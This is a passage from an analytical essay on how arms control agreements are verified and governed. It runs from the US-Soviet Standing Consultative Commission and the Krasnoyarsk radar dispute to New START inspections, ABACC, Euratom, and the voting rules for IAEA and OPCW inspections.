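The involvement of outsiders was more closely linked to success. Of the ten agreements that substantially involved an international organisation, seven succeeded fully, compared with two of the other nine. If organisations made no difference, a split at least this favourable to them would still occur about one time in twenty. The pattern is stronger for third-party states, which acted as guarantors or helped to carry out the agreement. By Lippert's ratings, eight of the nine agreements with such a state succeeded, compared with one of the ten without. This difference is unlikely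 to be due to chance, but the third parties may not have caused it, because outside states may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look stable.

Peace is also an imperfect measure of how well verification works. The treaties on Svalbard (1920) and the Åland Islands (1921) and the 1936 Montreux Convention on the Turkish Straits count as successes, yet Lippert gives them no points for monitoring or inspection. Inspectors could also catch a violation promptly and still fail to prevent the war that followed.

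In her master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, Budlong (2021) studied which agreements last. From a list of 48 agreements compiled by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, she kept the 29 that had entered into force. She used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that marks each feature as present or absent and looks for combinations shared by cases with the same outcome. She counted an agreement as long-lived if it lasted more than 24 years.

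Her final formula links long life to a body for settling disputes, the absence of a verification regime, and at least one nuclear-armed member. She describes the nuclear-armed member as a necessary condition. In the method's usual notation, however, the plus signs in the formula mean "or", so any one of the three features is enough for a long life and none is necessary.

The result on verification has a fairly ordinary explanation. Seventeen of the 29 agreements have no verification regime, and these include two voluntary export-control groups that have lasted more than 45 years. Most of the agreements with verification are between the United States and Russia, and Budlong did not adjust for agreements written to expire on a fixed date. She counted many agreements as short only because they were less than 24 years old, but counted a treaty absorbed by a successor as still in force. She also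 treated verification by satellite alone as equivalent to on-site inspection. Budlong acknowledges most of these limits and does not claim that removing verification would make an agreement last. The thesis can't be used to study size, because its only data on membership is whether a nuclear-armed state belongs.

For his doctoral dissertation, *Governing Insecurity*, Andrew Reddie built a dataset to compare agreements' membership and type of verification with their compliance. According to Budlong, he found no significant difference in compliance between bilateral and multilateral agreements. In a small sample, that could mean either that the difference is small or that there are too few cases to detect it. He also found a substantial risk of non-compliance both among agreements with no verification and among those with the most stringent kind, which includes challenge inspections.

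### Why strict verification can look ineffective

States demand strict inspections when they expect others to cheat, so Reddie's last result does not show that challenge inspections cause cheating. In a hypothetical case, 10 per cent of agreements with little temptation to cheat and 60 per cent of those with strong temptation would suffer a violation without strict inspection, and strict inspection would halve either rate. If states used it only where temptation was strong, violations would appear in 30 per cent of the strictly inspected agreements and 10 per cent of the rest. The rate would be three times as high under strict inspection, even though strict inspection had halved it in the agreements that used it. Good inspectors also uncover cheating that would otherwise be missing from the data, which makes the comparison even more misleading.

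Koremenos and Raustiala assume in their theory that states include a monitoring provision only when the problem requires one. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (2018) describes a dilemma in which fear of cheating favours a more legally binding agreement, but such an agreement also constrains the states that sign it. A comparison of small and large agreements therefore needs to account for what the parties feared when they designed them.

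The record also leaves out agreements that states failed to conclude. Budlong dropped 19 of Kreps's 48 agreements because they had not entered into force, which was reasonable for a study of how long agreements last. But if large groups often fail because they can't agree on inspections, studying only agreements that entered into force will make large groups look more successful than they are. Leaving out pairs of rivals who never drafted an agreement has the same effect on how successful pairs look.

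In the Uppsala data, it is also hard to separate the effect of the number of parties from the effect of who they are. Much of the two-party evidence comes from treaties between Washington and Moscow, which had large nuclear arsenals, their own satellites and decades of practice negotiating with each other. For two smaller states without satellites, inspecting each other might not be enough.

The 99 mechanisms also provide less information than 99 independent observations would. Negotiators who choose party-on-party inspection for one obligation in an agreement will probably choose it for the next. A standard correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of mechanisms per agreement and *ρ* measures how alike the mechanisms within an agreement are, from 0 to 1. With *m* at 3 and an assumed *ρ* of 0.8, the 99 mechanisms provide about as much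 information as 38 independent ones. The real figure is probably lower, because the same two governments wrote many of the treaties.

More careful coding would solve only some of these problems. Koremenos and Raustiala used a random sample of 235 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. At least two trained coders read each agreement, and on average they disagreed on about 4 per cent of 375 questions. This protects against one researcher's bias and against picking famous cases, but the coders were still reading treaty texts. Koremenos and Raustiala cite earlier research on environmental agreements, which found that much of the reviewing happened outside the formal legal structure. Kaplow (2014) also observes that the extent of violations within a single institution varies over time even when its design stays the same.

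The data show that pairs of states nearly always inspect each other, while larger groups use an institution about half the time. They don't show whether adding members makes a violation easier or harder to detect. To find out, researchers would need a list of known violations, with the date each began, the date inspectors first noticed it, and who was inspecting at the time. The list would be short and would miss undetected violations.

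## Two-party commissions and regional inspectorates

Two states that inspect each other still need a forum for resolving disputes about what they find. Washington and Moscow set up a joint commission for this purpose in 1972 and included a similar one in each of their later nuclear arms treaties. Brazil and Argentina also inspect each other, and the European Union has its own nuclear inspectors, but in both regions the IAEA checks the same plants. No outside body checked American and Russian compliance with their treaties.

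### How a two-party commission works

The first commission came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In May 1972 the talks produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and an interim agreement on missile launchers. The U.S. and Soviet governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972) created the Standing Consultative Commission that December. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy and sent whatever staff it thought necessary. The commission was to meet at least twice a year, normally in Geneva, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

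The regulations of the Standing Consultative Commission fit on one page. The commissioners took turns to preside, and each side paid its own costs. When possible, the commissioners told each other in advance what they planned to raise, but either could bring up any matter within the commission's remit at a meeting. Between sessions they could write to each other. Proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

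In September 1979 the serving American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, and a former one, Sidney Graybeal, described the work to senators in a closed session. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) is the declassified record. A typical American complaint began when intelligence analysts noticed something odd in the Soviet Union. Officials from several agencies studied it and recommended whether to raise it, and the president decided. The commissioner then put the question to his Soviet counterpart, and the two sides discussed it until the Americans were satisfied or gave up. No third party could rule on an unresolved complaint, so Washington could accept the situation, take the complaint to ministers or leave the treaty.

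The ABM Treaty required the commission to consider questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". One side could therefore ask about a strange building without accusing the other of a violation. Graybeal thought privacy also helped, because outsiders who heard about a question might immediately conclude that there had been a violation and that the agreements were collapsing.

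Privacy was less absolute than the regulations suggest, because in practice either government could end it. When Graybeal told the senators that neither commissioner had a veto over the American government, the committee's chairman, Frank Church, said this seemed to contradict the rule. Graybeal replied that the negotiating record made clear that Washington could publish if it thought this was in its interest.

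By then the commission had held fifteen sessions. The Americans had raised eight compliance issues and the Soviets at least five. Graybeal considered only one of the Soviet complaints legitimate, which was about shelters that the Americans had put over missile silos. Some complaints had visible results. In 1975 the Americans asked about an air-defence radar that the Soviets had apparently been using during missile tests, and although Moscow denied any breach, the activity soon stopped. In 1976 the Soviets admitted that they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers, and agreed to hold replacement submarines back from sea trials until the dismantling was finished.

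Graybeal concluded that the commission worked well. He had helped to run it, and the Senate was then considering a second SALT treaty that would depend on the commission. But the case of the delayed launchers is good evidence for his view, because the Soviets had to admit a fault and accept a temporary restriction.

Graybeal also warned that the Soviets could use American questions to work out what American satellites and listening posts could detect. An intelligence officer joined the delegation to prevent this. Graybeal knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had stopped the Americans from raising an issue and defending their position. But that need did affect how they raised issues, and they might have had to argue a case without showing their best evidence.

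### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the Krasnoyarsk radar was almost 3,000 miles from the Soviet Union's north-eastern border. A radar deep inside a country can help guide interceptors that defend its interior. Such radars take years to build, so a government that already has them could build a nationwide missile defence much faster.

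The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar broke the treaty. The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* gives this account from a classified American report. Moscow answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, but the American analysts thought it unsuitable for that purpose.

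Soviet officials privately knew that the Americans were right. In an internal note of December 1986, which George Washington University has published in translation, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. He added that Moscow had told the Americans many times that the radar was for space tracking. The commission could do little about this, because its procedures suited honest misunderstandings or faults that the other side was willing to correct, and the Soviet government was now knowingly giving a false explanation.

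Some members of the Reagan administration wanted to abolish the commission. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, argued that it was a technical forum for discussing ambiguities, whereas the problem was violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. He had a point about the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the commission was still useful for other business. In the spring of 1985 it produced two "common understandings", on the ABM Treaty and on an earlier agreement to reduce the risk of accidental war, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported.

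The bargaining over the radar moved to more senior officials. One Soviet briefing for a summit, also published by George Washington University, suggested that as a last resort Moscow dismantle the radar's equipment if both sides gave up for ten years their right to leave the ABM Treaty. It advised leaving the other American accusations to the commission. Graybeal had told the senators in 1979 that linking one compliance issue to another was a mistake, but by the late 1980s both governments were linking the radar to much bigger questions. A formal review of the treaty stalled in August 1988, and according to Asia Times the United States began to tie progress in nuclear arms talks to the radar.

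That month the United States complained, in a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988), that it had been pressing the Soviets for more than five years, in the commission and elsewhere. The Soviets offered to turn the site into an international space centre. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, suggested that they could dismantle the radar, salvage some of their investment for other uses and issue a joint statement on the treaty with the United States. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar was "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). The Soviet leadership had decided to demolish it.

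The case was a success for national technical means, since the Americans found the radar long before anyone could use it. It is a less clear test of a confidential commission, because the Americans publicly called the radar a violation almost immediately. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission and the Soviets equally determined not to give one. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, similarly argues that public allegations made it harder for the commission to resolve disputes during Reagan's first term.

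Public pressure may still have helped in the end, as may the change in Soviet leadership. The two explanations are hard to separate because the pressure continued throughout the dispute and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the middle of it. An independent panel could probably have decided within months whether a radar so far inside the country complied with the treaty, but the Soviets might well have refused to sign a treaty that gave a panel this power, or ignored its decision.

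### Inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 INF Treaty kept the two-party design, with a joint Special Verification Commission, but added inspectors. Satellites alone were not enough to verify a ban on a whole class of missiles while a factory was still making similar ones.

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, about 600 miles east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned. It also assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, with a first stage that looked much like the SS-20's. Nobody looking from above could tell which missile was in a canister leaving the plant, so the Americans needed inspectors at the gate around the clock. Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

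Any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to stop at the gate. The inspectors could measure its cargo, and at Votkinsk they could also X-ray missile canisters from the side. Each year they could ask to have a limited number of canisters opened. They were allowed to patrol the perimeter but not to enter the factory, so they could find out what came out of the plant while learning very little about how the Soviets made it.

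Elsewhere, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, for a total of 185. Each side could also send inspectors to check the initial declarations and watch the destruction of missiles. All the treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001, although the ban had no end date. Americans stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009 under a separate treaty, START I. New START, which followed it, had no permanent monitoring at factories.

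In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American inspection rights under the INF Treaty had ended 13 years earlier, and the treaty's commission had not met since 2003. It did not meet again until late 2016. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of its own violations, including deploying missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia claimed could fire cruise missiles. The treaty ended in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues blame the collapse partly on the parties' failure to make full use of the commission. They recommend raising suspicions early and privately, before each side commits itself in public. This is sensible advice, but judging by the Krasnoyarsk case, it would probably not have been enough if Russia had already decided to keep the missile.

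Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts no known major failures to detect cheating under the INF Treaty, START I or New START. That record is impressive even if some violations remain unknown. In the cruise-missile case, however, the evidence came from American intelligence, and finding the missile did not save the INF Treaty. Baker's finding concerns detection and is little evidence of whether two rivals can agree on how to respond to a violation.

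### New START's quota and its data

Under New START, each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Ten of these inspections were at bases with deployed missiles, bombers or submarines, and eight were at places such as storage sites and repair plants that held only non-deployed items. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it with the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

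The inspectors saw only a small sample, but the hosts could not know in advance which missile they would choose. If a government understated the warheads on a tenth of its missiles, spread evenly across its bases, ten random checks a year would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one false declaration in the first year, and about a 96 per cent chance over three years. Random checks are good at detecting widespread cheating but unlikely to find a single hidden weapon, which fits the traditional aim of detecting militarily significant violations.

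Inspectors also needed a list to check. The two governments exchanged some data almost daily and a complete set of about 100 pages every six months, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. Each government could compare a notice that a missile had moved between bases with satellite images and with what its inspectors found on their next visit. A false entry would therefore have to be consistent with the notices, the images and the inspectors' findings.

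buzb.uz's *New START expires* gives totals of more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications. The first figure is plausible, because two governments making 18 inspections a year each for nine years would make 324. It also implies that both used nearly all of their quota.

### How the system stopped

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions made it harder for its inspectors to work. The treaty's joint commission was due to discuss this in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the meeting. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and Russia remained a party, as European Pravda's *Росія каже, що готова до нового світу без ядерних обмежень* (2026) points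 out. There had been no inspections for almost three years before the suspension, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* dates the halt to 2023.

Russia said that it would still respect the numerical limits. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data. Such retaliation is the main sanction available in a two-party system, and it leaves both sides knowing less. A larger body can keep inspecting its other members when one stops cooperating, but with two members the whole system stops.

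The limits apparently outlasted the inspections. *After New START* (2026) says American officials reported that Russia stayed below the limits until the treaty expired. The officials could draw on years of earlier inspections and data, and Russia's missile force changes slowly. Their confidence would presumably have fallen with each year without an inspection, particularly about the number of warheads on a missile, which satellites can't count.

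Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits for another year if Washington did the same. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally accepted. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time since 1972 no treaty capped the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

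Both governments now depend mainly on satellites and other national technical means, and New START's ban on interfering with each other's monitoring no longer applies. Some smaller arrangements, such as a 1988 agreement to give notice of long-range missile launches, do not depend on the treaty, but none allows an inspector to look inside a missile.

No successor to New START was under formal negotiation in November 2026, and the governments disagree about who should take part. The American under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", as quoted in Briefly's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms*. Washington wants China to join, which Beijing has resisted. Russia wants Britain and France to take part if the talks become multilateral, according to Kommersant's *Рябков напомнил о необходимости привлечь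 Британию и Францию к переговорам по ДСНВ*. If all five states inspected one another, there would be 20 inspection relationships, compared with two under New START. Any of the five could also block decisions in a joint commission that needed everyone's agreement.

On 1 October 2026 Putin again offered to return to talks but received no answer, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable and no plan for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for expecting a formal dialogue with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

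### Brazil and Argentina

ABACC also began with two rivals, Brazil and Argentina. In the 1970s and 1980s both had nuclear programmes partly outside international inspection, and neither belonged to the NPT. Argentina revealed in 1983 that it had secretly learned to enrich uranium, and Brazil made a similar announcement in 1987. Enrichment can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so each had reason to wonder what the other was doing. Their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants, and in July 1991 the two governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and to create ABACC to check this.

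Plant operators in Brazil and Argentina report their nuclear material through their national authority to ABACC, which has its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. Inspectors from each country then visit plants in the other. Most inspectors work for nuclear organisations in their own country and join ABACC only for individual missions, during which they answer to it. ABACC's permanent staff evaluate the results. The posts of secretary and deputy secretary alternate between the two nationalities.

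So far this resembles the arrangement between Washington and Moscow, with a small shared office added. The larger difference came in December 1991, when Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement. The agreement, in force since 1994, puts all nuclear material in both countries under IAEA safeguards. ABACC and the IAEA coordinate their visits and share some equipment, but each must reach its own conclusions. If the IAEA suspected that Brazil had diverted uranium, it could take the case to its Board, where neither Brazil nor Argentina has a veto.

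The IAEA's participation also made the arrangement more useful to the other three parties. Other countries had no particular reason to believe assurances that Argentina and Brazil gave each other. The Quadripartite Agreement gave those countries an independent source of evidence before Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

### Euratom

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is older than most IAEA safeguards. Its 1957 founding treaty gave the European Commission the power to inspect civil nuclear material in the member states, including France, which later built nuclear weapons. The inspectors are Commission officials, so the member states do not inspect one another as Brazil and Argentina do. Companies that run nuclear plants also report directly to the Commission.

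The Commission can penalise a company that breaks the rules by issuing a warning, putting the plant under outside administration for up to four months or taking away its nuclear material. In 1990 it placed a fuel factory at Lingen in Germany under administration. The IAEA has no comparable power over companies and has to deal with governments. The Commission has this power because Euratom's members have accepted European law in many other areas, and two rivals that distrust each other would be unlikely to agree to it.

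The NPT raised the question of whether other countries should rely on Euratom's findings. Euratom's members without nuclear weapons wanted to keep their own inspectors and avoid paying for a second set. The Soviet Union objected that American allies would then be inspecting themselves. Under an agreement signed in 1973 and in force from 1977, Euratom continued to inspect, and the IAEA checked Euratom's findings, partly by taking its own measurements.

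At first, inspectors from both organisations did much the same job at the same plant. In 1992 the two organisations agreed on a "new partnership approach", under which one inspector could often do a task for both. They also shared instruments, laboratories and training. The IAEA could then spend fewer inspection days in Western Europe, though it still had to draw its own conclusions.

### Whether neighbours go easy on each other

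Regional inspectors may be reluctant to accuse a neighbouring country. The two governments trade with each other and may be military allies, and a scandal at one country's plant could hurt the nuclear industry in both. An inspector on loan from a national nuclear agency may also expect to work later in his career with the people he is inspecting.

The usual reply is that the IAEA draws its own conclusions. In an invented example, a regional body has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a diversion and the IAEA independently has a 50 per cent chance, so together they have a 90 per cent chance. If the regional inspectors deliberately ignored the diversion, the chance of detection would fall to 50 per cent.

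The reply is weaker if the two inspectorates share the same instruments and samples, because one tampered camera could deceive both. Suppose half of the IAEA's chance of detection in the example depended on equipment the regional staff could interfere with. If they helped to hide the diversion, the chance of catching it would be only 25 per cent. Sharing work saves money, but the IAEA has to keep enough of its own measurements and enough control over shared equipment to notice when its partner is wrong.

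Brazil and Argentina had a further reason to be strict, at least at first, because each had to worry about the other building a bomb. An Argentine inspector who ignored missing Brazilian uranium would have been endangering his own country. This incentive has probably weakened as the two became friendlier. They also share some interest in limiting outside inspection. Neither has signed the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access to look for undeclared activities. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports, decided to accept a regional arrangement like theirs as a temporary substitute for the Protocol when members consider selling enrichment technology. ABACC's inspections of declared plants, however good they may be, are a poor substitute for the right to look for undeclared ones.

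A dispute in 2004 showed why the IAEA's separate role matters. Brazil had put up panels to hide the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende, arguing that it needed to protect industrial secrets. The IAEA objected, and after months of negotiation Brazil let IAEA inspectors see more of the surrounding pipes and valves while keeping the centrifuges partly hidden. There is no public evidence that Brazil was diverting uranium. Argentine inspectors were already visiting Brazilian plants, but the IAEA still insisted on enough access to check for itself.

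## Large treaty organisations: seats, votes and the decision to inspect

The IAEA could hold out for better access at Resende because no single state can veto a decision of its Board of Governors. The Board and the OPCW's Executive Council make most compliance decisions on behalf of much larger memberships, and the CTBT provides for a similar council once the treaty enters into force. It therefore matters who sits on these councils and how many votes each decision needs.

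| | IAEA Board | OPCW Executive Council | CTBT Executive Council (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 35 | 41 | 51 |
| Seats for technical weight | 13, for advanced nuclear technology | 16, for the largest chemical industries in each region | At least a third of each region's seats, for relevant nuclear capability |
| Term | One year for those 13, two years for the rest | Two years | Two years |
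| Ordinary majority on substance | More than half of those voting | Two-thirds of all members (28) | Two-thirds of all members (34) |
| Special majority | Budget: two-thirds of those voting | Stopping a challenge inspection: three-quarters of all members (31) | Approving an on-site inspection: 30 votes |

### How states get a seat

Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. It then adds the most advanced member from any of eight geographical areas that the ten leave out, which in practice brings the total to 13. The General Conference elects the other 22. Five come from Latin America, four each from Western Europe and Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, and one each from the Far East and from South East Asia and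 the Pacific. Two more seats are shared among areas in Africa and Asia. An elected member can't run again for the next term, but a designated member can return every year, so the leading nuclear states have nearly permanent seats.

States argued about how to share the Board's seats before the agency existed. In the 1956 negotiations Belgium, then a major uranium producer, argued that producers had a right to seats because there would be no agency without them. According to Mayhew, India warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. In 1988 a working group tested six ways of sharing the seats, including by population, nuclear research and financial contribution, and decided that no single factor was enough.

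Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the states in each region choose that region's members. As a rule, sixteen seats should go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions: five in the Western group, four in Asia, three each in Africa and Latin America, and one in Eastern Europe.

The CTBT would give ten seats to Africa, ten to North America and Western Europe, nine to Latin America and the Caribbean, eight to South East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East, seven to Eastern Europe, and seven to the Middle East and South Asia. A state's capability would be measured partly by how many of the treaty's monitoring stations it hosts and how much it pays. One seat in each region would rotate in alphabetical order, so a small state would eventually get a turn without winning an election.

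### What an abstention does

The IAEA Board decides most questions by a majority of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of the Board, or 24 members, must attend. If only 24 attend and all vote, 13 votes carry a decision, and abstentions lower that number. The OPCW's Council calculates its majorities from all 41 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

If 15 members of the IAEA Board support a resolution, 8 oppose it and 12 abstain, it passes. A similar split on the OPCW's Council, with 18 in favour, 9 against and 14 abstaining, would leave the resolution ten votes short. A government can therefore block a finding at the OPCW by abstaining, without openly defending the accused, whereas at the IAEA it would have to vote against the finding.

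### Starting an inspection

If a government suspects that another is making nerve gas in a pesticide plant, Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows it to request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other state's territory. It sends the request to the Executive Council and to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff. The Director-General checks that the request is in order, begins preparations, and gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The accused state must admit the inspectors. It may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and propose alternatives to full access, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

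The inspection does not need the Council's approval, although *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the accuser as asking the Council to launch it. The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes. Stopping an inspection takes the votes of 31 of the 41 members, so any 11 can prevent that by supporting the inspection, abstaining or staying away. If the accuser and the accused both have seats, nine of the other 39 members are enough.

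The CTBT reverses the presumption, so an on-site inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members voted for it. The council would have 96 hours to decide on a request. But once the inspectors had sent in a progress report, an approved inspection would continue unless a majority of all members voted to end it.

If a 51-member council used the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, 39 members would have to vote against an inspection to stop it.

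| For | Against | Abstaining or absent | Chemical rule | Test-ban rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 16 | Goes ahead | Refused |
| 29 | 2 | 20 | Goes ahead | Refused |
| 30 | 21 | 0 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 13 | 38 | 0 | Goes ahead | Refused |
| 12 | 39 | 0 | Stopped | Refused |

The test-ban rule blocks an inspection even when 29 members vote for it and only two vote against. The accused state needs 22 members to withhold their support, and most of them can abstain. Under the chemical rule, it would need 39 governments to vote against the inspection. States that trade with both sides will often prefer to abstain, so how a rule treats abstentions probably matters more than its exact threshold.

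Two arguments support the stricter test-ban rule. Earthquakes and mining blasts can look like small nuclear tests, so a rule that let any suspicion trigger an inspection might send inspectors to many of them. The accuser would also have better evidence to show the council, because the treaty's monitoring network supplies the same data to every member. By contrast, a government that suspects a hidden nerve-gas plant may have only secret intelligence, and might never persuade 30 others without revealing how it got that intelligence.

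### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

Despite the easier rule, no state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A lack of violations can't fully explain this. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, OPCW inspectors and the Syrian authorities discovered large quantities of chemical weapons that Syria had not declared, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Syria had joined the convention in 2013, so any other party that knew where to look could have demanded an inspection.

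One reason is that requesting an inspection is politically risky for the accuser. It must put its name to the request and give the information behind it, which may reveal its intelligence sources. The inspectors' final report goes to every party. The Council then considers whether a breach occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it examines whether the accuser should pay part of the cost.

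An inspection that finds nothing can leave the accuser worse off. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that a plant is making nerve gas, and inspectors would have a 40 per cent chance of finding proof if it were. The overall chance of finding proof is only 28 per cent. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability that the plant is making nerve gas is still about 58 per cent (0.42 divided by 0.72), but the accused state will announce that the OPCW has cleared it, and many governments will believe this.

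The accused state can also easily retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's military laboratories, and the accuser would need 31 votes on the Council to stop it. The convention requires states to refrain from unfounded requests, but the voting rule makes a vindictive request as hard to block as an honest one. Governments with many sensitive sites have the most to lose from such an exchange, and they are often the ones with the intelligence needed to make an accusation.

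Governments also have less drastic options under the Chemical Weapons Convention. One state can privately ask another to explain itself, and the other must answer within ten days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the requesting state can ask again through the Council, which tells all the parties about the request and can have experts examine the evidence. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, the requesting state can call for a special session of the full Conference. The OPCW has also developed investigations that do not require one state to challenge another, such as the visit Britain requested after the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury.

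The right to a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, because a state can't be certain that nobody will ever use it, but the size of this effect is impossible to measure. The deterrent has probably weakened with time, since every government knows that a first request after so many years would look exceptionally hostile.

### Inspections without an accusation

Routine inspections avoid most of these difficulties because nobody has to allege a violation, and a visit does not imply that the owner has done anything wrong. Article IV of the convention requires systematic inspection of every site where a state stores or destroys chemical weapons, with monitoring instruments left in place. States must also declare industrial plants that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities, and inspectors check the declarations on site, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, published by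 India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. In its first seventeen years the OPCW carried out more than 5,000 inspections in 86 countries, none of them challenge inspections.

Routine inspectors visit only declared sites, so the convention's most direct way to check whether a state has declared everything is a challenge inspection, which another government must request. A treaty can therefore have frequent inspections and very broad rights to investigate suspicions, yet still miss a hidden stockpile because no government is willing to accuse another.

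### Russia's lost seat

A regional group at the OPCW usually agrees on one candidate for each of its vacant seats, and the Conference approves the list. In November 2023, however, Russia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine competed for three East European seats. Russia received 65 votes, one fewer than it needed, according to *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (TASS, 2026). It had never been off the Council before. *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected to the Executive*, from Lithuania's Foreign Ministry, attributes the result to a growing view that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and violations of the convention were incompatible with a seat.

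Russia has run every year since and lost by wider margins. It received 56 votes in 2024, as 112.ua reported, then 51 in 2025 and 46 in November 2026, when Poland won 117 and Estonia 111. The 2025 contest went to a vote of the whole membership because the East European group could not agree on a list, according to *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW* (2025), by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW.

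Russia objects that outsiders are now choosing its region's representatives. According to TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections* (2026), its deputy envoy, Azar Dzhioev, warned that any party could now demand a vote on a regional nominee it disliked. The convention partly supports him. Under its rules, the states of a region choose their own representatives, and one of the five East European seats goes "as a rule" to the country with the largest chemical industry, presumably Russia. But that wording allows exceptions, and the convention does not specify how to fill seats when a group is deadlocked.

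Russia also complains that states with shared military obligations hold over a third of the Council, as TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026) reported. This is plausible, because Slovenia, Slovakia, Poland and Estonia are all in NATO and, with ten allied members from the Western group, would have 14 seats. That is the smallest number that can block a decision needing 28 votes, but to pass one they would need 14 more votes from other regions.

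When Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Council, it lost one vote out of 41 but no veto power, since it had none. It can still request a challenge inspection, and if another state accuses it, it can take part in the Council's review of the inspectors' report. Its exclusion may harm the OPCW more than Russia if governments that sympathise with Russia become less willing to accept the Council's findings.

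### The IAEA's stalled enlargement

The IAEA's Board has grown three times, most recently in 1990, when an amendment adding a seat for China took effect. African states had particular trouble winning seats at first. In 1961 the General Conference approved more elected seats and reserved three for Africa and the Middle East, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African candidate. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some members called second-class membership.

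In 1999 the Conference approved an amendment further increasing the number of seats to 43. Two-thirds of the agency's members must accept it before it takes effect, and by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had done so. Acceptances rose by eight between 2017 and 2025, or one a year. New members raised the number required from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, or four every three years. At those rates the shortfall is growing. allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member* reports that Timor-Leste became the 182nd member in September 2026, which raises the requirement to 122.

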